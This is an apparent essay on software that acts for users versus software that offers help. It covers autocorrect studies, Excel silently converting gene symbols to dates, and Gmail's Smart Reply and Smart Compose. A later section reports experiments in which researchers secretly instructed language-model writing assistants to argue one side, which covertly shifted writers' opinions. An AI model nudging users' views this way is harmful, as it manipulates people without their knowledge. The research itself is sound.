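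Palin, Feit and colleagues collected typing data from 37,370 volunteers for *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019). Each volunteer copied fifteen English sentences on their own phone through a typing-test website. The researchers used a program to infer from changes in the text when autocorrect or the suggestion bar had supplied a word.

| Aids used during the test | Words per minute, all volunteers | Words per minute, US subsample |
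|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Suggestions only | 32.8 | 35.4 |

All three groups left between 2.2 and 2.4 percent of their text wrong. The speeds don't prove that autocorrect made anyone faster, because people chose their own settings. In the US subsample, 1,475 people selected to match the population more closely, neither group that used an aid differed significantly from the group that used none. The sorting into groups was also imprecise. Someone who had autocorrect on but made no mistake that triggered it would have counted as using no aid. When the researchers checked their program against screen recordings of fifteen people, 11 of the 43 events it had labelled as autocorrections were something else.

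The evidence that suggestions slow people down is stronger because it includes a controlled experiment. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) compared keyboards that showed suggestions always, never, or only when a probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard more, but took longer on average.

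Eye tracking helps to explain the delay. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) recorded where people looked while they typed on their own phones. People who checked the suggestion bar picked nothing in 68 percent of cases, and the algorithm caused only about half of these failures. In 43.6 percent of cases, people looked at the right word but still typed it by hand. The human averages in Li and Feit's later simulation paper show how little people gained from checking the bar. They looked at it during 56 percent of words and picked from it for 18 percent. They spent a fifth of their looking time on it and saved 14 percent of their keystrokes.

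Even accurate suggestions do not always make typing faster. Roy and colleagues varied the accuracy of suggestions shown to 36 people copying text. Only the most accurate suggestions increased speed, and only on phones and tablets, not on desktop computers. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that suggestions made people faster, though fast typists gained less. Their participants were writing image captions rather than copying text, so the suggestions may also have saved them some thinking. The suggestions also made the captions shorter and more predictable, which matters more when software suggests whole sentences.

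### Why a correction can cost less than an offer

An offer takes the user's attention whenever they read it, even if it is useless, while a correction does so only when they check it or have to repair it.

Alharbi and colleagues analysed data from 150 paid online workers who each copied 30 short phrases on their own Android phones, using the researchers' corrector in place of the phone's. The corrector made 1,238 corrections, of which 93 percent were right, so a wrong one appeared about once in fifty phrases. Repairing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average. People picked words from the suggestion bar about one second after their last keystroke.

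If the software had offered all 1,238 corrections instead of making them, and each offer had taken one second to read and answer, the offers would have taken about 20 minutes. Repairing every wrong correction would have taken about 8 minutes. With these figures, acting without asking is better when the corrector is right more than 82% of the time (1 − 1/5.5). The corrector was right more often than that, so it was better to act.

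This result depends on how much harm the unrepaired mistakes do. In the experiment, 36 percent of wrong corrections stayed in the text because people missed them or didn't bother to fix them. If each one does more harm than losing about half a minute, offering corrections becomes the better choice. A friend can usually understand a text message with a wrong word in it, but a wrong name in a job application could easily do more harm than that.

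The comparison also holds only if people read offers before they accept them. Some early spellcheckers suggested replacing "cooperation" with "Cupertino", the Californian city, and the mistake appeared in documents published by the United Nations and NATO.

Alharbi and colleagues' direct speed comparisons are less useful. Words picked from the bar took two seconds longer than the average word, but they were also longer. Alharbi and colleagues report that autocorrect had no significant effect on speed, but at least one of their printed numbers must be wrong, because a test statistic of 5.15 for about 4,500 phrases would be highly significant.

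Counting seconds per correction also leaves out the benefit of being able to type less carefully. Roy and colleagues summarise an experiment by Banovic and colleagues in which more accurate autocorrect let people make more mistakes and type faster. In *The Fasinatng... Fascinating History of Autocorrect*, the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who typed the first draft of a book on his phone, credits autocorrect for the freedom to type less carefully.

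### Seeing, reversing and learning from mistakes

A wrong correction appears at once, a few millimetres from where the user is typing, and one press of the backspace key can often restore the original. In Alharbi and colleagues' experiment, people immediately reversed 30 percent of wrong corrections this way. Because the correction changes a single word that the user has just typed, they don't need to search for the mistake or remember what the word was.

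A keyboard can also use a reversal as evidence. According to Apple's guide to the first iPhones, each time a user rejected a suggestion for a word, the phone became more likely to accept what they had typed. In the noisy-channel formula, each rejection raises P(*w*) for the typed word, so the employee of TGE should have to correct the keyboard only a few times. The Office Assistant could have used refusals in the same way when people turned down help with a letter.

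Autocorrect's weak point is that typists can easily miss a correction, because they are usually looking at the keys instead of the text. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people looked at the keys about 70 percent of the time when typing with one finger and 60 percent when using their thumbs. They glanced at the text about four times per sentence.

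A wrong correction can also be harder to spot than the typo it replaced. A participant in a study by Alharbi and colleagues typed "sholid" for "should", and autocorrect changed it to "solid". Most readers could have guessed what "sholid" meant, and a spellchecker would have marked it. A spellchecker doesn't mark "solid" because it is a real word, even though the sentence no longer makes sense.

Even minor mistakes are irritating. Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that autocorrection directly affected how frustrated people felt and how mentally and physically demanding they found typing. *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences* (Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger) reports that people were evenly split on whether they trusted autocorrect, and that those who scored higher on neuroticism trusted it less.

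### Names, slang and small languages

Many of the wrong corrections in Alharbi and colleagues' experiment involved names, including Diane, Lara, Omaha and Doyle. A surname may be rare in general but common in one person's messages, so the error recurs until the keyboard learns the name. Correctors can also make mistakes when they use context. Word changed "gorilla warfare" to "guerrilla warfare", which is a sensible guess but might annoy a wildlife biologist, as Lewis-Kraus observes in a passage that Gruber (2014) quotes.

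The experiments probably understate these problems. Alharbi and colleagues took their phrases from a collection of work emails in which only about 1.4 percent of the words were missing from a standard vocabulary of 64,000. Palin and colleagues note that the share can exceed 20 percent on Twitter. People choose spellings such as "gonna" and "sooo", and a corrector that restores the dictionary form changes their tone. In *Error-free writing, at leasg most of the timr*, Miler, Algera and van der Hoeven (2023) call autocorrect a "normative force" for a similar reason, and argue that people's unpredictable use of language will always overwhelm it.

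Speakers of small languages have a more basic difficulty, because developers have less text from which to estimate how common each word is. If a keyboard doesn't support the language at all, people must either turn correction off or use a corrector for a different language. For example, "nad" is an everyday word in Welsh, but an English-only corrector treats it as a typo for "and". Undoing a correction takes one keystroke, which is a minor nuisance if mistakes are occasional but a major one if there are several in every sentence. It helps if the keyboard learns from these reversals, but the writer still has to teach it the language one word at a time.

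### Swear words and underlined corrections

For years, iPhones were notorious for changing a common swear word to "ducking". Apple had good reason to set a very high threshold for inserting swear words, since an unintended obscenity in a message to someone's boss does far more harm than a typo. But that risk doesn't justify replacing a swear word that the user has typed correctly.

Long before this, Microsoft Word's developers kept a list of "words which should neither be flagged nor suggested", according to the passage Gruber quotes. Word would not suggest an obscenity as the correction for a typo, but it also would not flag one that the writer had spelled correctly.

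Apple changed its approach with iOS 17, which it announced in June 2023 and released that September. The keyboard now learns from users who swear on purpose. It also briefly underlines each word that autocorrect has changed, and tapping the word restores what the user typed. The underline shows users which word to check, and unlike an offer, it requires no answer when the correction is right.

Undo restores the original text exactly, but only until the user sends the message, which is often within a second or two of the last correction. Since 2022 Apple's Messages app has let people edit a message for up to 15 minutes after sending it, though the recipient may already have read it. Users are most likely to miss a correction to the last word, because they may press "send" without looking up from the keys.

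## Spreadsheets that turned gene names into dates

Like a phone keyboard, Microsoft Excel changes what people enter, but often in cells nobody is looking at. When someone types, pastes or opens data, Excel guesses whether each entry is text, a number or a date. If it guesses a date, it stores the date and discards the original characters. This caused trouble in genetics, where researchers refer to genes by short codes called symbols. Excel converted SEPT2, the symbol for the gene septin 2, to 2 September, and MARCH1 to 1 March.

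According to Microsoft's help page *Set automatic data conversions*, Excel also removes the leading zeros from 00123, keeps only the first 15 digits of longer numbers such as credit card numbers, and reads 123E5 as 12,300,000 because E can mean "times ten to the power of".

### What happens to SEPT2

Suppose a program for analysing gene activity writes its results to a text file, and in 2016 a researcher opens the file in Excel to tidy it for publication.

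| Step | The cell shows | The cell contains |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes the text file | SEPT2 | SEPT2 |
| The researcher opens it in Excel | 2-Sep | 42615 |
| The researcher reformats the column as text | 42615 | 42615 |
| The researcher saves the workbook and the journal publishes it | 42615 | 42615 |

Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so it stores 2 September 2016 as 42615. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) explains that if someone spots the date and changes the cell's format to get the gene symbol back, they get a five-digit number instead. Excel doesn't notify the user at any step.

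Closing the file without saving undoes the conversion, because the text file still contains SEPT2. Once the researcher saves, the workbook holds only the number, and a reader who has only the workbook must work out the original name. Anyone who knows that the column lists human genes can guess that 2-Sep was SEPT2, so *Mistaken Identifiers* (Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues, 2004) goes a little too far in calling the conversion irreversible. But 1-Mar could be either MARCH1 or MARC1, which are different genes, and only another column that identifies the gene can settle which. The web tool described in *Gene Updater*, which reverses the conversions, repaired 22 of 28 damaged files and failed on those where this ambiguity arose and no other column resolved it.

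### How common the errors are

Zeeberg's group discovered the problem while testing two gene-data programs that kept rejecting certain gene names as "unknown". They listed 30 names that Excel turned into dates, including DEC1, a gene linked to oesophageal cancer. More than 2,000 of the 60,770 labels that the Japanese institute RIKEN had given to pieces of cloned DNA were also at risk, because they had forms like 2310009E13, which Excel reads as a number in scientific notation. The group found a converted name in LocusLink, a carefully maintained public database, which had taken it from a map matching human genes to mouse genes. They asked Microsoft to stop making these conversions by default, but did not measure how often published papers contained the error.

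Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta published *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), which measured how common the problem was. They downloaded 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their scripts treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the rest of the column for dates and similar damage. They opened every suspect file to check. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6 percent) had errors. The 987 damaged files contained 23,861 converted names, about 24 per file. In 166 of those files, nothing else identified the genes. The rate was higher in a public archive of gene-activity data, where 228 of 574 files with gene lists had errors.

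The paper attracted a lot of attention, and Abeysooriya's team, which included Ziemann, expected the errors to become rarer. They searched 166,139 open-access papers with a word beginning "genom" in the title or abstract and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel. Errors appeared in 3,436 of these, or 30.9 percent.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
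| Papers with Excel gene lists | 936 | 1,491 | 1,579 | 1,412 | 1,653 | 1,823 | 2,223 |
| Share with errors | 30.1% | 32.9% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

The rise from 19.6 to 30.9 percent at least partly reflects differences between the surveys, so it doesn't show that researchers became more careless. The second survey covered far more journals, and its software also looked for five-digit numbers, which the first had missed. Files with these numbers made up about 16 percent of the damaged files in a subsample, so excluding them would lower the rate only to about 26 percent. The different journals and years presumably explain the rest. The yearly figures are better evidence of a trend because they were all produced by the same method, and they show no decline after 2016.

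*Gene Updater*, the only one of these sources with a later count, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022, or 35 percent. The comparable figure from the 2021 survey is about 21 percent, not 31 percent, because both are shares of files. The difference is weak evidence of a trend, since the sample is small and the files were chosen differently, but the errors had clearly not gone away.

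The extent of the harm from these errors is less certain. Abeysooriya and colleagues mention the argument that the errors hardly affect papers' conclusions, but reply that they are a symptom of a wider reliance on spreadsheets in which mistakes go unseen. Neither survey traced a false conclusion to a converted gene name. The errors are more likely to harm other researchers who reuse the published lists, because a search for a gene will miss it if its name has been replaced by a date.

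### New names for the genes

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which names human genes, knew about the problem for years. It first tried to teach people how to prevent the conversions, but could not reach everyone who lists genes in Excel, according to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020). It then consulted researchers who worked on the genes about renaming them. Their first reactions were mixed, and it took several rounds of consultation before the committee went ahead. During 2019 it changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, MARCH1 to MARCHF1, MARC1 to MTARC1 and DEC1 to DELEC1, and renamed the other genes in each family. The news spread only in August 2020, when the committee published new guidelines.

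The committee renamed 27 genes in all, according to *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022). This was a concession, because *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, also by Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, makes stable symbols a priority. Doctors, patients and charities now use the symbols, and the committee can't tell all of them about a change. Older papers still use the old symbols, so readers have to know both.

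Renaming also fixed only part of the problem. When Abeysooriya's team loaded the gene names of several hundred species into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them, from 104 species and strains. Excel's language settings also affect which names it converts. In a few published files, the human gene AGO2 had become August 2, probably because someone's Excel was set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, in which August is "agosto".

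### A new setting and an old default

Microsoft added its first controls over these conversions in July 2022, for people testing early versions of Excel on Windows. The controls covered leading zeros, long numbers and the letter E, but not yet dates. In *Control data conversions in Excel* (2022), Microsoft's Chirag Fifadra acknowledged that customers had complained about the conversions for years. Microsoft said in a forum notice of the same title that it was not changing Excel's defaults.

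Excel's setting for date conversion became available in October 2023 to all users of recent Windows and Mac versions (Fifadra, 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*). It applies when people type, paste, open text files or use find and replace, but not while a macro, a small program inside a workbook, is running. An optional warning also appears before Excel converts data in a text file, and lets the user open the file once without converting it. Several users replied to Fifadra's announcement that Excel still converted their data with every option switched off. Nobody has checked these complaints, and one concerns data that another program sends straight to Excel.

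The setting keeps JAN1 as text, but Excel may still turn JAN-1 or JAN 1 into a date. This probably explains why another Microsoft help page, *Stop automatically changing numbers to dates*, still says that users can't turn off date conversion. The page's example is 12/2, which contains a slash.

In 2026, Excel still converts gene names to dates by default. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, remark that renaming human genes proved easier than removing a spreadsheet default. Other spreadsheet programs have changed their defaults, though in both directions. In 2016, Ziemann's team found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, converted them. By 2021, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

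### Whether the conversion helps more than it harms

Microsoft defends the conversion on the grounds that it makes dates easier to enter. Harkins (2023), in *How to Control Data Conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, likewise calls Excel's guessing helpful "for most of us". It probably is, because Excel can sort dates and count the days between them only if it stores them as dates, and far more people type dates than gene symbols.

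Automatic conversion can be worthwhile on average even if it severely harms a few people. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people enter a million items that look like dates, of which 999,000 are dates and 1,000 are gene symbols. If each correct conversion saves three seconds and each wrong one wastes half an hour, Excel saves people about 830 hours in total and wastes 500. Under Horvitz's rule, Excel should also convert, since the probability of a date is 0.999 and the action threshold is about 0.998. But the whole loss falls on people who work with genes, while hardly anyone notices the seconds saved.

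This calculation treats every entry alike, although Excel could use the surrounding cells to distinguish them. A cell that reads SEPT2 is very unlikely to be a date if the cells above and below it contain gene symbols. Ziemann's scripts recognised a gene list from five symbols in 20 rows. Microsoft could hardly write a separate rule for every profession, but a general rule, such as leaving a column alone if nearly all of it is text, would have kept most of the benefit and prevented much of the harm.

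Microsoft defends the conversion with the example of 12/2, which many people do type as a date. The gene lists were damaged by a different conversion, that of names like SEPT2. Few people probably type 2 September that way, with no space. Excel could stop converting that form by default and still recognise dates with slashes, hyphens or spaces.

Users are more likely to notice when Excel fails to convert a date than when it wrongly converts a gene name. If a date is left as text, the user will probably find out when a calculation fails or the rows sort in the wrong order, and can then convert the column. When a gene name becomes a date, everything appears to work. This is a good reason for Excel to convert less.

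### Errors that nobody reports

The gene errors left hardly any trace in product logs, although errors of commission usually do. Bruford and colleagues wrote that people with lists of tens of thousands of genes "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring". A list of some 20,000 human genes contained at most 27 of the symbols that the committee later renamed, so someone who checked 100 rows at random would have had about a one in eight chance of seeing any. Sorting the column brings the converted names to the top in seconds, but only someone who already suspects a problem would think to sort it.

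If Excel had learned from its users, as phone keyboards do, it might have made the problem worse. If it had counted every unreversed conversion as correct, then after 98 of them Laplace's rule of succession would have given a 99 percent chance that the next was right, even if all 98 had been wrong. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that users welcome silent actions, unless the developer knows how often users notice them.

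Complaints also depend on someone noticing the damage. Many of the comments below Fifadra's 2023 announcement concern phone numbers and other long numbers, where the damage is easy to see. Even so, one user writes that colleagues noticed the problem only after importing the damaged numbers into the company's customer database. The off switch similarly protects only people who know they need it. If a colleague opens the same text file with the default settings, the software converts the gene names again.

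Collections of known failures are no better guide to how common silent conversions are. Thorne and Collins attributed only six of 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures to the software's own limits or silent conversions, compared with 71 to ordinary mistakes with formulas and data. But the archive they used contains only errors that somebody noticed and traced to a spreadsheet.

Researchers found the gene errors by comparing the files with outside information. Zeeberg's programs used a list of valid gene names, and the later surveys searched thousands of files for entries that could not be genes. Such checks can be very accurate. In the 2021 survey, the software flagged 3,470 papers, and the team found only 34 false alarms when they opened the files. Ziemann and colleagues offered their scripts to journals in 2016 so that editors could screen files before publication. Five years later,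 according to Abeysooriya's team, journals still had no system for doing so.

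## Suggested replies and sentence completion in email

Unlike Excel, which changes cells without notifying the user, email programs that suggest text show the user every word and send nothing until the user presses a button. Google launched Smart Reply in November 2015 in Inbox, an alternative app for Gmail. Smart Reply showed three short answers under an incoming message. Smart Compose, which followed in May 2018, suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types.

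Suggested replies and sentence completion only make offers, as the Office Assistant did, but they are much easier to ignore. They are therefore a fairer test of whether an offer is harmless if it takes effect only when the user accepts it.

### How Smart Reply picked three answers

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, report that about a quarter of email replies contain 20 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words. Typing even a short reply is a nuisance on a phone, so Google built a system that handled each incoming message in four steps:

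1. A neural network estimated the probability that the user would answer the message from a phone. Its evidence included the words in the message, whether the sender was in the user's address book, and whether the user had replied to that sender before. If the probability was below a threshold, the system suggested nothing. This step was meant to screen out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics, and only about 11 percent of messages passed it.
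2. A slower network scored possible replies by how likely each was to follow the message. For a message *o* and a reply *r* made up of the words *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the score was P(*r* | *o*) = P(*r*₁ | *o*) × P(*r*₂ | *o*, *r*₁) × … In other words, the network multiplied the probability of the first word by the probability of the second word given the first, and continued to the end.
3. The search covered only an approved list of replies. Real emails contain plenty of sentences that Google did not want to suggest, such as "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". The team collected a few million of the most common sentences, used software to group them by intent, starting from about 100 groups defined by hand, and asked human raters to check the results.
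4. The system went down the ranking and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already picked. The network also strongly favoured saying yes. If the top two replies included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the system replaced the third with the best negative reply. Someone invited to a meeting could therefore decline with one tap as well as accept.

When Google switched off the rules that kept Smart Reply's suggestions varied, people clicked on suggestions about 7.5 percent less often. With the full system, people used Smart Reply for 10 percent of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) puts the share at about 12 percent by May 2017.

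Kannan's team thought it might be better to show suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does little harm. This fits Horvitz's rule, which sets a low threshold for making offers with little downside. The first network had the same weakness as the Office Assistant's letter rule, since it predicted whether someone would reply, not whether they wanted help replying. But the suggestions appeared at the bottom of the message, so a wrong guess didn't interrupt anyone.

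### Why the prototype kept proposing "I love you"

An early prototype suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). The engineers had trained the network to predict likely replies. "I love you", "Thanks" and "Sounds good" were all very common in email, so they were safe guesses when the network was unsure.

The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is generally. The simplest adjustment divides P(*r* | *o*) by P(*r*). Suppose, with made-up figures, that a colleague asks whether Tuesday or Wednesday would suit.

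| Reply | Share of all replies | Probability after this message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| I love you | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| I can do Tuesday | 0.01% | 0.8% | 80 |

Ranking by probability alone puts "I love you" second and the useful answer last. Ranking by the ratio puts the useful answer far ahead, because the colleague's question makes it 80 times as likely as usual. Kannan and colleagues describe their correction as light. This is sensible because using the full ratio would rank extremely rare replies too high. For example, a sentence that makes up one reply in a billion would score 1,000 if it had a one-in-a-million chance of following this message.

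### Smart Compose and its confidence threshold

Smart Compose can't use an approved list, because it has to continue whatever the user has begun. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model trained on about 8 billion English emails. The model uses the subject line, the message the user is answering, and the date and time, which helps it suggest "Good morning" or "Happy Thanksgiving" when they fit. Its target response time is 60 milliseconds or less for nine requests out of ten, because people notice delays longer than about a tenth of a second.

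The model works out several continuations and shows only the best one, and only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for length. If the adjustment is a plain average over the *n* words, then

score = (log P(*w*₁) + log P(*w*₂) + … + log P(*w*ₙ)) / *n*

where each word's probability depends on everything before it. Without the adjustment, long suggestions would hardly ever appear. But it also means that a long suggestion can pass the threshold with a much lower chance of being right. Five words that each have a probability of 0.8 get the same score as one such word, although the chance that all five are right is only 0.33.

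Google found the same pattern when it checked how often its model's suggestions exactly matched the next words in emails people had already written. Depending on the model version, 84 to 85 percent of one-word suggestions matched, but only 32 to 44 percent of five-word ones. Many of the suggestions that didn't match may still have been good, but someone who accepts a long suggestion is often accepting words they would not have written.

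Google set the threshold by deciding how often suggestions should appear, rather than by comparing benefit and harm as in Horvitz's rule. Under a frequency target, a weaker model makes as many suggestions as a better one, but more of them are wrong.

Google did weigh the harm of one kind of error, though. In January 2018 a research scientist at the company typed that he was meeting an investor, and Smart Compose suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?" It suggested "her" for a nurse. The team tried several workarounds, but none was good enough, so it stopped Smart Compose and Smart Reply from suggesting gendered pronouns. "Not all 'screw ups' are equal," Gmail product manager Paul Lambert said in *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters report carried by Global News in November 2018. The ban affected fewer than 1 percent of the cases in which Smart Compose would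 have suggested something.

This was an easy and sensible precaution. It also shows that Google thought its suggestions could do harm, even though users could see a wrong pronoun and ignore it. At the time, Google also limited what users saw by keeping swear words, racial slurs, tragic events and its own business rivals out of its predictions.

### From short answers to whole drafts

In January 2026 Google replaced Smart Reply with Suggested Replies, which draw on the whole conversation and imitate the user's style. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the user can edit the draft before approving it. At the same time Google made Help Me Write, which drafts an email from a short instruction, free for everyone. In November it extended a non-personalised version to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools. Google (2026) says the feature is on by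 default and that users and administrators can turn it off.

Unlike Suggested Replies, Help Me Write drafts text only when someone asks for it. AI Inbox, another feature, lists the user's most important tasks and supplies draft replies ready to send. Google made it available on cheaper subscriptions in May, according to The Next Web (2026). Code in the Gmail app suggests that Google is working on a version in which its AI system, Gemini, carries out tasks from the list and marks them "Ready for review". In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar (2026) warns that such features are sometimes never released.

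Google's raters could check the replies on Smart Reply's list in advance, but nobody can do this for drafts written afresh for each conversation. Drafts also change the user's role. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Liye Fu's team that compared suggestions for single sentences with suggestions for whole emails. People given whole emails became editors and finished faster, while people given sentences felt more in control and wrote more original text.

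### How suggested replies affect the person who receives them

The sender approves a suggested reply, but someone else reads it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how such replies affect a conversation. They recruited 219 pairs of paid online workers to discuss a policy issue by text chat for about seven minutes. They randomly chose who got suggestions from Google's system, and nobody could tell whether a partner's message was a suggested one.

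People with suggestions sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute, and their partners liked them better. The researchers used the random assignment to estimate the effect of actual use, since people who choose to use suggestions may differ from those who don't. They estimated that going from no suggested messages to only suggested messages would raise a partner's rating for cooperation by 15.7 points and for affiliation, or warmth, by 21.8. Only about 14 percent of messages were suggested ones, and at that level of use the effects would be roughly 2 and 3 points. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 29 points for the cooperation figure.

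By contrast, the more someone believed that their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative and warm they rated the partner, and the more domineering. People were poor judges of this, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so some partners were presumably rated lower for messages they had typed themselves. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so people may have become suspicious because they already found their partner cold.

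A second experiment tested tone with 291 pairs. Some pairs got Google's suggestions, some got only positive or only negative ones, and some got none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions (*d* = 0.35) or Google's (*d* = 0.32) did. *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none. When the researchers left out the suggested messages, the differences nearly disappeared, so the suggestions seem to have changed the tone mostly by supplying the words.

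None of this amounts to much harm. It also comes from strangers chatting for a few minutes, who had no relationship to damage. Email between friends may be different. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that people see messages they believe to involve AI as less sincere, particularly in emotional contexts, and that they seem to object less to the AI than to the sender's lack of effort. (Hohenstein's team also cites a figure of 6.7 billion AI-written emails a day, on the basis that suggestions made up 12 percent of all Gmail messages. Google's 12 percent covered only replies sent from phones in Inbox, so the real number was probably far smaller.)

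### How slanted suggestions affect the writer

There is stronger evidence that suggestions influence the person who writes with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used an assistant similar to Smart Compose, based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media. Afterward, everyone answered a survey that included the same question.

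| | Assistant in favour | No assistant | Assistant against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a sentence argues the assistant's side, compared with no assistant | 2.04 times | – | 2.0 times |
| Shift in the opinions expressed in the post | *d* = 0.5 | – | *d* = 0.5 |
| Shift in the survey answers afterwards | *d* = 0.22 | – | *d* = 0.19 |

In the survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had no assistant. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. People who wrote quickly were more affected, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted by *d* = 0.34. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

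Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30 percent when it disagreed. Most also denied that it had affected their argument.

The experiment had clear limits. It covered a single topic, on which the researchers expected few people to have fixed views. Participants did not state their opinion beforehand, and they were surveyed soon after writing. The slant was also deliberately strong. When people argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to continue their argument, so the researchers had to repeat their hidden instruction throughout the text. An ordinary assistant, without such an instruction, would probably have suggested text that agreed with the writer.

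A follow-up study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 addressed some of these problems. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led it, and the team included several members of the first one, so it is not an independent replication. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

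In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant's suggestions favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and shifted less, so learning new arguments does not fully explain the effect. Dolan writes that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci is more cautious, saying that attitudes shifted when the analysis included these people and that merely seeing the suggestions "may be enough".

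In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the views of those without one did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, and telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

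*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, suggests how people can be influenced while feeling fully in control. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from the assistant's suggestions. Someone with mixed feelings about social media can agree with every suggested argument for it and still write a more favourable post than they would have alone. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation fits the experiments well.

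These results don't show that Gmail changes anyone's politics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that such influence may not matter much in a banal email, and most email is probably banal. But suggestions can be slanted without anyone intending it, as when Smart Compose associated investors with men. Because so many people use the same few assistants, even a small slant would push many of them in the same direction.

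### How much the suggestions help

The 10 percent gain in messaging speed and Google's usage figures support the view that people use these features because they save time. Chen and colleagues report that Smart Compose saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week, which is over 80,000 hours at 200 characters a minute. Averaged over Gmail's 1.5 billion users, however, that is less than one character each per week. Many of those users presumably never saw a suggestion, so most of the benefit must have gone to a minority who used the feature often.

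Suggesting a whole draft can save more typing than suggesting a phrase. Fortune (2026) reports Google's claim that 70 percent of business customers who used Help Me Write took Gemini's suggestion. That figure doesn't show how much time people spent checking and editing the drafts, which many people find slower than writing the text themselves, according to Scientific American.

Even so, hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). That figure covers AI writing tools in general, so it doesn't show how many people want unprompted suggestions.

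### What a required click secures

Requiring a click before a suggested reply is sent protects the sender and the recipient from obvious mistakes. An email cannot be recalled once it has arrived, so the check should come before sending. If the software suggests the wrong day or pronoun, the user can ignore the suggestion. This works best for short replies, which take a second to read. As drafts get longer, users are more tempted to skim them before pressing "send", and the click offers much less protection.

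Requiring a click to accept a suggestion does not protect the user's own opinion, because they have already read the suggestion by the time they decide. Declining it only keeps it out of the email. In these experiments, most people did not notice the slant, and telling them about it afterwards did not bring their opinions back. Making a slanted suggestion easy to delete therefore does little to reduce its expected harm.

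Better approval prompts would do little about this, but designers can limit when the software makes suggestions. Smart Reply was already designed to avoid sensitive topics, and banning gendered pronouns removed very few suggestions. Email programs could similarly stop suggesting text when someone is arguing about a public issue, but still help with meetings and thank-you notes, which probably account for most of the time saved. They could also wait until the writer has stated a view. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence, so later suggestions might affect the writer's position less, though none of these experiments tested that.

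## Subscriptions that renew themselves

With an automatic renewal, the seller takes another payment unless the customer acts to stop it, whereas Gmail sends a suggested reply only if the user presses a button. Lawyers call automatic renewal a "negative option", which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The term also covers free trials that turn into paid plans.

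Subscriptions renew by default, so the seller doesn't need to estimate what the customer wants. The seller also receives a full payment for an unwanted renewal, whereas Microsoft earned nothing when Excel damaged a gene name by converting it to a date.

### When silence is a good enough answer

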